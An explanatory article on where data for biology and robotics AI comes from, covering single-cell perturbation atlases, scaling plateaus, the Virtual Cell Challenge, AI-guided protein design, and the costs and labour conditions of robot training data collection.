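Wild organisms already contain some useful data. If a mutation breaks an essential protein, organisms that carry it tend to die out, so its absence from living species suggests that it is harmful. AlphaMissense, a model that predicts which human mutations cause disease, learned partly from such absences. After calibration on as few as 20 known structures, ESM2, a model trained on hundreds of millions of protein sequences, could predict which parts of a protein touch. Sequences from new species could therefore improve protein models without anyone perturbing a cell.

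Basecamp Research, a London company, collects samples from soil, water and other habitats around the world to find such sequences. Before starting the company, its founders, Glen Gowers and Oliver Vince, crossed Iceland's Vatnajökull ice cap with a handheld DNA sequencer and solar panels, and sequenced microbes along the way. Most field sampling needs less equipment. A collector brings sterile tubes and filters, preserves the DNA with chemicals or by keeping it cold, and records details such as location, temperature and acidity. A laboratory can sequence the DNA later, then use software to assemble the fragments and identify likely genes.

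Permission can be harder to get than equipment. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement in force since 2014, a country can require collectors to obtain consent before taking genetic material and to agree on how to share any benefits. A company may need separate permits for research, entry to a protected area and export, as well as the consent of local communities. Basecamp's agreements include royalties for partners in the countries where it collects.

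Once a sequence is in a public database, anyone can download it without visiting the country it came from. In 2024, governments therefore agreed to set up the Cali Fund, which asks large companies that profit from such sequences for a voluntary contribution of 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. Basecamp's approach gives source countries a more direct claim on the benefits, but negotiating country by country is slow.

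Wild sequences help most with proteins. They show which variants survived, but not how a human liver cell would respond to a new drug.

### From a dish to a patient

Most cells in these atlases come from cell lines, which can keep dividing in a dish. Many of these lines came from tumours. Cell lines lack the blood supply, hormones, immune cells and neighbouring tissue that affect a cell in the body. Replogle and colleagues found that even two cell lines, one from leukaemia and one from the retina, can respond very differently to the same perturbation. Naef and Bronstein, who favour large-scale measurement, acknowledge that cell lines are weak predictors of what happens in people.

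The projects' own descriptions can hide this problem. UCSF says that Tahoe-100M maps 60,000 "drug-patient interactions", but no patient took the drugs for this experiment. Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025) describes the same combinations as drug-cell interactions in 50 cancer cell lines.

Shroff (2026), in *Illumina’s billion cell atlas tries to solve artificial intelligence’s data bottleneck*, replies that consistent measurements could still help researchers choose drug targets and avoid some late failures in clinical trials. This is plausible, because an early filter can save money even if it is sometimes wrong. But the filter can also reject good drugs. For example, a drug that directs immune cells to a tumour might do nothing in a dish without them.

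There is some evidence that better stand-ins can predict what happens in people. Researchers at the drug company Celgene used organoids, small clusters of cells that resemble an organ, to predict with 90% accuracy which drugs would harm the human gut. They could check their predictions against what had happened to patients, which is much harder for a new drug target because nobody has yet tested a drug against it in people. Illumina's atlas also includes beating heart cells grown from stem cells, which should be more realistic than a tumour line for studying heart disease.

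Researchers can also perturb cells inside a living animal, where the cells keep their blood supply and contact with neighbouring cells. Naef and Bronstein say that pooled experiments of this kind can test hundreds or thousands of possible drug targets. Those numbers are far smaller than the 10 million combinations in Illumina's design, and the results still come from an animal.

Even with realistic cells, researchers must decide what to measure. In *On Biological Data Generation (1/n)*, Koeris argues that a biological "data factory" should measure the right variables at the right level, and that volume is the wrong way to judge it. RNA counts miss much of what proteins do, and most experiments measure RNA only once. Part of Biohub's $500 million is for microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue, which would let researchers follow the same cell before and after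 a change.

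## Whether more cell measurements make better models

The big atlases are worth their cost only if training on more cells keeps improving models. Developers of single-cell models, which learn from the gene counts of individual cells, have mostly assumed that it will, because language models improved steadily with more text. Their training sets have grown from about a million cells to more than 100 million. But in the largest test of this assumption, most of the extra cells made little difference.

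### Where the gains stop

DenAdel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, gathered 22.2 million cells, pretrained 400 models and ran 6,400 evaluations. Performance levelled off at a fraction of the number of cells in current training sets. According to *Biotech's AI Revolution Will Be Won in the Lab*, a post on the blog idps, most models levelled off at about 1% of the 22.2 million, or roughly 200,000 cells.

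The simplest model was principal component analysis, an old statistical method that condenses thousands of gene counts into a few numbers. The most complex was Geneformer, which uses the same kind of neural network as a language model. They faced three kinds of task:

- cell-type classification, such as telling one kind of immune cell from another by its gene counts
- batch integration, which means placing cells of the same type close together even if they came from different laboratories
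- perturbation prediction, the task that a virtual cell model exists to do

The team tested the models both with and without extra training on the task. In the version without extra training, called "zero-shot", researchers use the model's internal summary of a cell as it is (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025, *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*).

A plateau in classification is not very informative, because many models already label 85 to 95% of cells correctly on standard tests. *Saturation in Single-Cell Foundation Model Benchmarks Signals Identifiability Failure, Not Solved Capability* argues that scores so close to the maximum can't show which model is better. The plateau in perturbation prediction is more worrying, because those scores are still far below the maximum. According to idps, neither adding more varied cells nor adding cells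 from a large Perturb-seq experiment helped.

Other researchers have found that scale helps. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* describes a newer version of Geneformer, pretrained on about 104 million cells, whose performance improved with model size according to a power law. Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology* also reports predictable gains from larger models. But these results mostly concern model size, whereas DenAdel and colleagues asked about the number of cells.

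The two are connected. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) argues that many studies add cells without enlarging the model, so the model's size becomes the limit. Suppose a model's error is 1/N + 1/D, where N is its size and D is the number of cells, both in arbitrary units:

| Cells (D) | Error if the size stays at 1 | Error if the size grows with D |
|---|---|---|
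| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that adding more cells no longer helped. The real formula is different, but it has the same kind of plateau.

This argument applies to pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts parts of a cell's gene counts from the rest. Pretraining loss can improve without the model getting better at predicting perturbations, and the paper acknowledges that a lack of variety in the data could be the reason. *PerturbDiff*, which was trained directly to predict perturbations, did not improve steadily with a larger model or more compute, so a bigger model alone is unlikely to be enough.

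### Baselines that are hard to beat

In 2025, several groups found that deep models predicted the effects of perturbations no better than calculations simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found that none of seven deep models, five of them pretrained on large collections of cells, outperformed deliberately simple methods.

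One of the simple methods predicts what happens when an experimenter perturbs two genes at once. It assumes that each perturbation changes a gene's activity by the same ratio as it would alone. With invented RNA counts, the predictions for three genes might look like this:

| Gene measured | Untreated | Gene A turned up | Gene B turned up | Prediction for both | Actual count for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
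| C | 10 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 31 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 22 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 48 |

For gene C, turning up A doubles the count and turning up B multiplies it by 1.5, so the additive method predicts 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 30. Biologists call it additive because they usually work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The method is nearly right for C and D but wrong for E, where the two perturbations reinforce each other. Finding genes like E is a major reason to want a model. Yet all seven deep models had a larger error than the additive method on a standard set of gene pairs, according to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026).

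The additive method needs a measurement of each gene alone. For a gene that nobody has perturbed, the simplest guess is the average result of the other perturbations. If three perturbations left gene C at 19, 15 and 14, the guess for a fourth is 16. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline beat the leading deep models. *Systema* reports that averages performed about as well as existing methods across ten datasets.

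A linear model adjusts that average. In the version that *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* writes out, the prediction is

x = b + g · W · p

where b is a starting level, g describes the gene being measured, p describes the perturbation and W is what the model learns. In practice g and p are lists of numbers and W is a table, but single numbers are enough to show the idea. If b = 16, g = 2, W = 0.5 and p = 3, the prediction for gene C is 16 + 3 = 19.

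Averages do well partly because many perturbations affect a cell in similar ways. A method that predicts only this shared reaction can get a respectable score without using any information about the gene the experimenter turned down.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute started an annual contest in 2025 to test whether a model could replace a Perturb-seq experiment. For the first year, it measured about 300,000 cells from H1, a human embryonic stem cell line, after turning down 300 genes one at a time. Roohani, Dobin and colleagues explain in *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that most public perturbation data come from cell lines that divide indefinitely, such as the K562 leukaemia line. Stem cells regulate their genes differently, so an entrant could not do well just by memorising responses from those lines.

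Entrants could train on 150 of the perturbations. Another 50 were for the live leaderboard and 100 for the final test. The contest used three scores.

The differential expression score is the share of affected genes that the model identifies. If turning down a gene changes 30 others and 12 of them are among the model's top 30 predictions, the score is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4.

The perturbation discrimination score checks whether a prediction resembles the right experiment more than the wrong ones. The organisers rank all N real results by their distance from the prediction. If the correct one ranks r-th, the score is

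1 − (r − 1) / N

With 100 experiments and the correct one in eleventh place, that gives 0.9. Guessing gives about 0.5.

The third score, mean absolute error, is the average difference between the predicted and measured activity of every gene. Predicting no change is very hard to beat on this score. Suppose a perturbation changes the activity of 30 out of 10,000 genes by 10 molecules each. Predicting no change gives a total error of 300, or 0.03 per gene. A model that gets all 30 right but is off by 0.1 on each of the others has an average error of about 0.1, more than three times as large.

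Almost every entry did worse than the baseline on this third score, as Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges. Falling below the baseline carried no penalty, and the top teams concentrated on the other two scores. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by the entrant claudiachu99, describes teams inflating their scores by submitting untreated cells as raw counts and perturbed cells on a logarithmic scale.

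BioMap Research won in 2025 with a pretrained model, but it also gave the model simple statistics such as each gene's average activity. The team said AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines. A regression method from 1970 led the table for a while and finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

For 2026, Arc used six measures instead of three and made the task harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that entrants received no training set and had to predict responses in cell lines they had seen only in their untreated state. This is closer to what biologists need, because many human cells are difficult or impossible to perturb in a laboratory.

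| Place in 2026 | Team | Score | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of more than 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets |
| 3 | Xaira | 0.3263 | Its own experiments and outside ones, over 37 million cells |

Illumina's lead of 0.1051 was about five times the gap between second and seventh place. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas for the lead, and the result is the best evidence so far that measuring perturbed cells on a large scale improves models. But Illumina also had its own statistical method for weighting each earlier experiment, so the atlas may not explain the whole lead. FlowState beat Xaira without owning a laboratory, though it depended on large-scale measurements by others. Its datasets came from 128 studies and covered 86 cell contexts, and the team spent much of its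 effort making them comparable.

The leading teams all started from real measurements of the same perturbations in other cells, then adjusted them. DeepTech深科技 reports that public data from K562 cells already covered 277 of the 300 genes in the test. The adjusted predictions captured what cells have in common but missed much of how cell lines differ. For the same perturbation, the best models' predictions for different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the real responses.

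They also predicted too many effects. A typical perturbation in the validation cells significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award event that current models add little to a direct measurement from another cell line.

*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues), published on 1 December 2026, reports a more encouraging result. The team, mostly from Google and the University of Pennsylvania, trained a language model on more than 564 million cell profiles, then adjusted it on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. The model predicted how each response differs from the average one, so predicting the average itself did not count as success.

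Repeats of the same experiment never agree perfectly, so the team scored each model against the best result that the noise allows. CellGemma recovered 49% of that achievable signal across 32 tests. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%. A large pretrained model can therefore beat the average by a useful margin. The comparison doesn't show how much of the margin came from the 564 million cells and how much from the change in what the model had to predict.

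### Explaining the plateau

Supporters of bulk measurement have several replies to DenAdel and colleagues, one of which is that most of the cells in the large collections were never perturbed. *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* found that the training-set average usually beat two well-known models, scGPT and scFoundation, and noted that neither had seen perturbation data during pretraining. This is a good reason not to treat 100 million unperturbed cells as equivalent to an atlas like Illumina's. It does not easily explain why adding Perturb-seq cells didn't help, though those cells may have been of little use if the models did not learn which gene the experimenter had changed in each one.

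Another reply is that the scoring measures favor models that predict the average. This is clearly true of mean absolute error. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, says that pretrained models do better on some newer measures and that "the jury is still out". The 2026 contest weakens this reply, because its broader set of measures still showed that some models predicted nearly the same response in every cell.

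Noise could also hide real improvements in models. If two runs of the same experiment disagree about which genes changed, a model that predicts the true effect will look wrong much of the time. Uneven numbers of cells make this worse, since averages of fewer cells are noisier. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) reports that correcting for uneven cell counts improved both the measurements and the models trained on them.

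An experiment could distinguish these explanations from a true ceiling. Illumina, for instance, could train models on 10, 50 and 150 of the cell types in its atlas and test them on the same 20 others. It would then vary the number of cells per perturbation, the share of perturbed cells and the size of the model, one at a time. It would also need to measure the 20 test cell types twice to find out how well a perfect model could do.

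| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too few interventions | Scores rise with more perturbed cells but not with more untouched ones |
| Too little variety | Scores rise with more cell types, even if the total number of cells stays the same |
| Noise | Scores rise with more cells per perturbation |
| Models too small | More cells help only when the model grows too |
| Poor measures | Scores for effects specific to one cell type rise while mean absolute error stays flat |
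| A true ceiling | Nothing helps, and scores stay well below the agreement between repeats |

The last result would apply only to models and measurements like the ones tested. RNA counts might not contain enough information to predict some responses. If so, measuring proteins could help even though measuring RNA in another billion cells would not.

### Choosing each experiment from the last result

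Some biologists would rather spend the money on fewer, better-chosen experiments. The blog idps calls large-scale collection a "kitchen sink" approach and argues for small, specialised models trained on data that a team produced to answer one question. Peptone, the company that owns the blog, works this way on proteins without a fixed shape, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Choosing each experiment based on the last result can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses that kills a cell line, and knows that the highest dose does. Testing every dose takes 1,024 wells. Testing the middle dose, then the middle of whichever half contains the answer, and so on, takes ten. But the ten tests have to run one after another, so they could take ten weeks if each takes a week, while all 1,024 wells could run in the same week. The ten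 results are also of little use for other questions, whereas researchers can reuse an atlas.

AI models can make the same kind of choice when the options are too complicated to put in order. Adaptyv, a company with an automated wet lab, describes a loop in which a model proposes a batch of molecules, then uses the measurements to choose the next batch.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran such a loop with GPT-5 and Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains a cell's protein-making machinery but no living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, or about 6,000 per round, the companies reported a production cost 40% below the previous best. The experiment shows that a model can direct bulk measurement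 at a single goal. It is less clear how much GPT-5's choices contributed, since testing thousands of recipes at a time would probably have turned up some good ones anyway.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports results from far fewer measurements. Two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Claude chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran public protein-design software and picked about 30 designs per target in each run. Adaptyv and Twist Bioscience then made the proteins and measured how tightly they bound.

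Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and 14 of the 15 targets got at least one binder. When Claude Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 35.1% of its designs succeeded, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, maltose-binding protein, had confirmed binding. Its smooth surface gives a binder few places to attach.

Adaptyv calls the campaign "open-loop" because Claude received no measurements until it had finished designing, so the campaign did not test learning from each result. It also does not show that biology can do without large datasets. Claude needed so few new measurements because it used structure-prediction software, which exists because structural biologists had already filled the Protein Data Bank with their measurements.

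### Why a binder is easier than a cell

A designer of binders needs only one design to work. If each design has a 10% chance of binding and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 30 works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A model with mediocre predictions can therefore still produce an excellent binder, which laboratory tests will identify. A virtual cell model, by contrast, has to predict what thousands of genes will do after a particular perturbation, and nobody can pick the best of 30 predictions without running the experiment that the model was supposed to replace.

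Claude could also choose an easy solution when designing the protein by picking its shape and the part of the target it attached to, whereas a virtual cell model has to handle whatever cell a biologist is interested in. Binding involves two molecules and has one main measure, the strength of the attachment. Proteins also reuse a limited set of folds, and Drug Target Review points out that cell states have no comparable limit.

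A binder that works in a test tube may still do nothing useful in the body. Adaptyv lists the later steps as manufacturing, function in living cells, more realistic tissue models and safety in patients. At each step, the results get harder to predict and measurements usually cost more.

CellGemma offers some evidence that an atlas can help choose experiments on living cells. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues wanted thyroid cancer cells to display more of the protein GPNMB, so that engineered immune cells could recognise and kill them. They used the model to screen 15,000 compounds, then tested selected ones that were absent from its training data. Some increased GPNMB on the cancer cells and helped the immune cells kill them, though the effects varied between cell lines. As with the binders, the team needed only a few of the predictions to be right.

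## What physical data cost

An hour of ordinary single-camera footage sells for as little as 15 to 20 yuan ($2 to $3) in China, according to a data supplier quoted in 凤凰网's *机器人训练数据被曝反复转卖，来源不明数据低至每小时3元* (2026). At the high end, the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) reports that Encord, a San Francisco company whose staff steer robot arms through household tasks, charges up to $1,000 an hour. Robots cost more than cameras, but much of the price difference comes from wages and wasted recordings.

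### The cost of a usable hour

A usable hour is an hour of recording that survives quality checks and can be trained on. Its cost is

cost per usable hour = (w + e + p + c) / u

where w is wages, e is wear on the equipment, p is premises and c is checking, all for one hour of work. The share of that hour that ends up as usable data is u. Halving u doubles the cost, even if nobody's pay changes.

Several of these inputs are public for a teleoperation station in China. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, from insidecm, gives wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour and an average price of 308,100 yuan for a Leju humanoid robot. According to 钛媒体's *谁在赚机器人的「学费」？*, an operator produces two to three usable hours of data in an eight-hour shift, and one robot often needs two people.

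Gao Bo, a mother in Shandong, earns 20 yuan an hour by filming her chores with a worn camera for six hours a day, according to Rest of World. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that a Chinese platform rents out recording devices for 19 to 39 yuan a day. One supplier told 钛媒体 that it gets at least one usable clip from every three or four, which it considers efficient.

| Yuan per hour of work | Teleoperation station | Camera worn at home |
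|---|---|---|
| Wages | 47 (two people) | 20 |
| Equipment | 43 (assuming the robot lasts 7,200 working hours) | 5 (average rent over six hours) |
| Premises | 10 (assumed) | 0 |
| Checking | 20 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) |
| Total | 120 | 30 |
| Usable share | 31% | 30% |
| Cost per usable hour | about 380 ($56) | 100 ($15) |

The teleoperation figure is below the 500 to 1,000 yuan that Chinese suppliers charge, but it is probably too low. It is based on a robot working eight hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years. If the robot stood idle half that time, the cost would rise to about 520 yuan. The table also includes only about 150 yuan of labour per usable hour, whereas insidecm estimates 265 to 2,244 yuan from the disclosures of AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. At the wages above, insidecm's range equals roughly 10 to 100 hours of paid work per hour of robot data. insidecm suspects that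 some of China's data factories are selling below cost.

The camera figure matches an estimate in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), where an unnamed industry expert says capturing footage costs about 100 yuan an hour. But the expert says preparing it for robot training costs another 500 to 700 yuan, which means fully prepared video could cost as much as teleoperated data. 易 reports that data recorded without a robot sells for only 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so most of it probably gets much less preparation.

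Labour costs far more in North America. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates $290 of labour per usable hour of teleoperation, with a range of $190 to $520, excluding the robot and premises. An ALOHA station costs about $20,000, according to *HumanScale* (2026), or less than $3 an hour over the same 7,200 hours of work.

Estimates like these depend heavily on the assumed wage. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, so an hour of demonstration took about 4.3 person-hours. Tesla offered data collectors up to $48 an hour in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and at that rate the labour would cost about $206. At the $7.25 an hour assumed in *SUN* (2026), it would cost about $31. Assuming such a low wage favours human operators over the paper's own automated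 method, which still became cheaper after 16 to 57 successful demonstrations.

One person recording human video produced about 45 minutes of footage in an hour, three times as much as with teleoperation. The gap in completed tasks was larger because people work faster with their own hands: 214 tasks per person-hour with human video, compared with 38 with teleoperation. Comparing the two methods by hours of footage therefore understates the advantage of human video. It also leaves out the robot data that developers still need to make the video useful.

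### The cost of a cell and a protein

A wet lab can use the same formula by counting cells that pass quality checks instead of usable hours. Suppose a laboratory runs a pooled Perturb-seq experiment on a million cells. All the prices below are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

| Cost per cell | Cents |
|---|---|
| Growing and perturbing the cells | 2 |
| Capturing and barcoding them | 3 |
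| Sequencing 20,000 reads per cell, at $1 per million reads | 2 |
| Staff time and checking | 3 |
| Total | 10 |

If 60% of the cells are usable, each usable cell costs about 17 cents (10 ÷ 0.6). A single cell is a poor measurement, so Illumina's planned atlas averages 100 cells for each combination of perturbation and cell type. At that average, one combination would cost about $17. A billion usable cells would cost $167 million. Testing every pair of the 7,664 genes in the immune-cell screen described earlier, with 100 cells per pair, would take about 2.9 billion usable cells and cost about $490 million for one cell type.

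Counting more of each cell's RNA, with 60,000 reads per cell instead of 20,000, would raise the cost of a usable cell to about 23 cents.

To test a designed protein, a laboratory has to order the DNA, make the protein and measure whether it binds to its target. If each test costs $200, including staff time and checking, and 90% of tests give a clear result, each usable measurement costs $222. That is much less than the $100,000 often assumed for a structure in the Protein Data Bank, but a binding test provides far less information about the protein.

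Finding a protein that binds costs more than testing one, because most designs fail. In Anthropic's campaign, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, so at $200 per test, each success would cost about $750. At the usual success rate of 10 to 15%, each success would cost $1,300 to $2,000. Failed tests still have some value because a model can learn from them, whereas Encord's operator deletes the recording when he spills the coffee.

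### How much data is missing

The best-known estimate of the data shortage in robotics comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large models.

A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar result. Suppose a model trains on 18 trillion tokens, or about 13.5 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 107,000 years to read them. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At a rate of one year of recordings per year, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

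This comparison is useful for showing scale but is a poor forecast. The pace of collection has already changed. Generalist's half a million hours of human activity amount to 57 years of recording. Reading time is also an odd way to compare the two kinds of data, because a reader takes in about four words a second, while a robot's cameras and joints produce thousands of numbers in that time. Nobody has shown that a robot needs as many years of recordings as a language model needs of reading.

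Other estimates are lower. Yao Maoqing of AgiBot thinks robots need about 100 million hours of data, while only a few hundred thousand effective hours exist. 钛媒体 reports a similar industry estimate.

| Who made the estimate | Hours needed | Hours available |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 876 million (100,000 years) | about 8,800 in the largest robot dataset |
| Yao Maoqing | about 100 million | a few hundred thousand |
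| Industry estimate in 钛媒体 | possibly more than 100 million | about 500,000 of high quality |
| Executives at the data company Micro1 | possibly billions | not given |

The last estimate appears in Humanoid.guide's *Human video data emerges as key to training humanoid robots*. Micro1 sells such data, and AgiBot created a company that does too, so both benefit if customers believe the shortage is large. Goldberg's figure comes from the size of language datasets, and the others look like rules of thumb. A better estimate would start from robots' performance. Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 model on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, which raised average progress across 72 tasks from 50% to 70%, according to 易. This gain is substantial, but it doesn't show how many more hours would bring average progress close to 100%.

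Companies could conceivably pay for even 100 million hours of data. At the rates in the first table, teleoperation would cost about $5.6 billion. Capturing video would cost about $1.5 billion, and preparing it at 600 yuan an hour would add nearly $9 billion. By June 2026, investors had put $10 billion into robotics that year, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights in the Miami Herald. Teleoperation would also occupy about 133,000 robots and 267,000 people for a year. Companies could reduce those numbers by using more human video or by recording robots already at work.

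Goldberg prefers to record robots at work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines have collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Customers pay for the sorting, so the recordings cost little extra. But they show parcels in warehouses, and a robot that folds laundry or loads a dishwasher needs different data.

### Hours of video and usable hours

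Memories.ai says its contributors recorded more than a million hours of first-person video in one month, which is twice the industry's estimated stock of high-quality data. This has not ended the data shortage, because how much of that video is usable depends on what a buyer needs.

钛媒体 distinguishes three standards for a usable recording. The lowest is that the person finished the task, nothing blocked the view and the sensors kept working. The second is that the recording has been cleaned, labeled and aligned to fit a customer's training software. The highest is that the recording makes the robot better. A supplier can deliver a thousand hours that meet the first two standards without improving the customer's robot.

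If only one in three or four of Memories.ai's hours were usable, the month's total would be 250,000 to 330,000 usable hours. Some suppliers report a higher usable share. Maxinsights, a Californian company, has captured more than 2 million hours and considers 1.5 million of them ready for models, according to Dina (2026), in *Maxinsights*. Those 1.5 million hours contain no robot commands.

An experiment by XDOF shows that recordings can pass inspection and still make a robot worse at its task. A robot trained to fold T-shirts succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. The team then added more demonstrations, all of which ended with a folded shirt, and the robot's successes fell to two and then to zero. According to 钛媒体, the added recordings contained pauses, hesitations and repeated grasps, which the robot had copied. The experiment covered only one task and one training method, but it is a good reason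 not to measure data only by the hour.

Variety matters too. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of data in two years from up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours per person. That could cover many homes and jobs, while the same total from a few thousand people making beds would be much less useful.

### The people who produce it

China had 64 robot data centres in use by the end of April 2026, and at least 90 counting those planned or under construction. Many contain replica homes, shops and warehouses. One centre run by a Shanghai robotics company employs hundreds of young people who wear headsets and exoskeletons all day, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026).

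People who record physical data for robots do repetitive work for low pay. Five people in the industry described their jobs in 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*. One of them, 22-year-old Xiao Sun, quit after a month. Sun worked six days a week, earning 120 yuan for each eight-hour day shift, and had to produce at least three hours of usable data per shift. Sun wore a headset and a charging backpack, held a gripper in each hand, and often folded one garment more than ten times. The grippers dropped soft clothes, and Sun had to start again each time.

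Li Zhe, who washed dishes and labelled parcels in a replica workplace in Guangzhou, worked for months without seeing a robot. The sensor glove was heavy and hot, and Li sometimes had to take it off to dry a sweaty hand, which could break the connection. *AoE* (2026) puts the cost of high-end headsets or motion-capture gloves at more than $2,000 per person.

Workers lose time and sometimes money when their recordings are rejected. At one company, a wrong setting ruined several hundred hours of data. Some platforms pay only for usable hours, so workers bear part of the risk. On the platform that rents out its devices, a worker who records three usable hours in a day at the basic rate of 20 yuan an hour earns 60 yuan and keeps 21 to 41 yuan after rent. Bonuses can raise the rate to 45 yuan an hour.

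Some collectors find things to like about the work. Gao Bo can do it while caring for her teenage son, and this is the first time anyone has paid her for housework. Another collector, in Beijing, enjoys seeing a robot learn from the recordings, although the robot also copied the collector's habit of closing the gripper when there was nothing to grasp.

In India, factories record employees doing their normal jobs. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, where she earns $90 a month for a six-day week. She had worn a camera three times before an NPR reporter told her that the footage would train robots to do her job (*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026). Some Indian workers do get hourly pay for recording.

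The robots may not take those jobs soon. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, an Indian company that sells this footage, expects robots to cost more than human labour in India. But the footage can also train robots for countries with higher wages. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, doubts that India's policymakers can move fast enough to retrain workers who lose their jobs.

American operators earn more, but their work is just as monotonous. Encord's operators spend whole days opening refrigerators or plugging cables into a copy of a data-centre rack. In 2024 Tesla advertised for people between 5 foot 7 and 5 foot 11 who could walk for more than seven hours a day. Some firms save money by hiring remote operators in Mexico and the Philippines.

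Recording everything in the cheapest country would make the data less varied. Objectways also pays Americans to film their housework, partly because homes differ between countries. Many Indian families eat from steel plates, for example, and a robot that grips a ceramic plate as firmly as a steel one might break it.

### Consent and bystanders

Wearing a camera is weak evidence of consent. Kirubakaran's employer told her to wear one, and she says she knows no other job. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, calls the practice "exploitation of labor". DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many workers fear surveillance and a lack of legal protection.

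Meaningful consent would require telling workers who will buy the recording and what it will train, and letting them refuse without losing pay. 易 describes a garment factory in China that offered its workers an extra 10 yuan an hour but didn't explain where the footage would go. The data sells for 10 to 30 times that amount, although the seller must also pay for equipment, processing and rejected footage.

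Shao notes that cameras can capture coworkers and passers-by. A worker's agreement to be recorded doesn't cover them. Suppliers check recordings for faces, phone screens and trade secrets, and deleting clips that contain them reduces the share of footage that can be used. Blurring a face saves the clip, but a colleague could still recognise the person by their voice, uniform or workbench.

Copying footage makes any promise about privacy harder to keep. 凤凰网 describes collectors who strapped two phones together with a rubber band, so that one recorded the footage a customer had ordered and the other made a copy. Footage of unknown origin then sells for as little as 3 to 5 yuan an hour, less than it costs to pay someone to record it. Some robot makers now use software to avoid buying footage they already own, but these checks don't protect the privacy of the people in it.

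### Which costs fall with scale

Equipment gets cheaper as companies buy more of it and use it for longer. *AoE* replaces special cameras with a smartphone on a neck mount. A handheld gripper costs $300 to $800, compared with more than $50,000 for an industrial teleoperation rig. In a wet lab, filling a sequencing run spreads its fixed costs over more cells. Tahoe mixes cell lines in one dish, which spreads the cost of the dish over more measurements.

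Simulation has the clearest economies of scale. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, an AI agent sets up simulated tasks, and the first hour of data for a task costs $107 on average. Each further hour costs $81 and requires no robot, operator or reset, although the recordings still need review. The saving is large compared with American teleoperation but small compared with the 800 yuan ($117) an hour a Chinese supplier quoted the team. Simulated recordings also have the errors in friction and contact described earlier.

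Human time is harder to save. Recording an hour of clothes folding takes an hour of a worker's time, no matter how many hours have already been recorded. Practice helps by reducing the number of rejected recordings. One collector in Chongqing says that beginners get 70 to 80% of their recordings accepted and experienced workers nearly all. Companies can also hire more people to get the data sooner, but the total hours of work stay the same.

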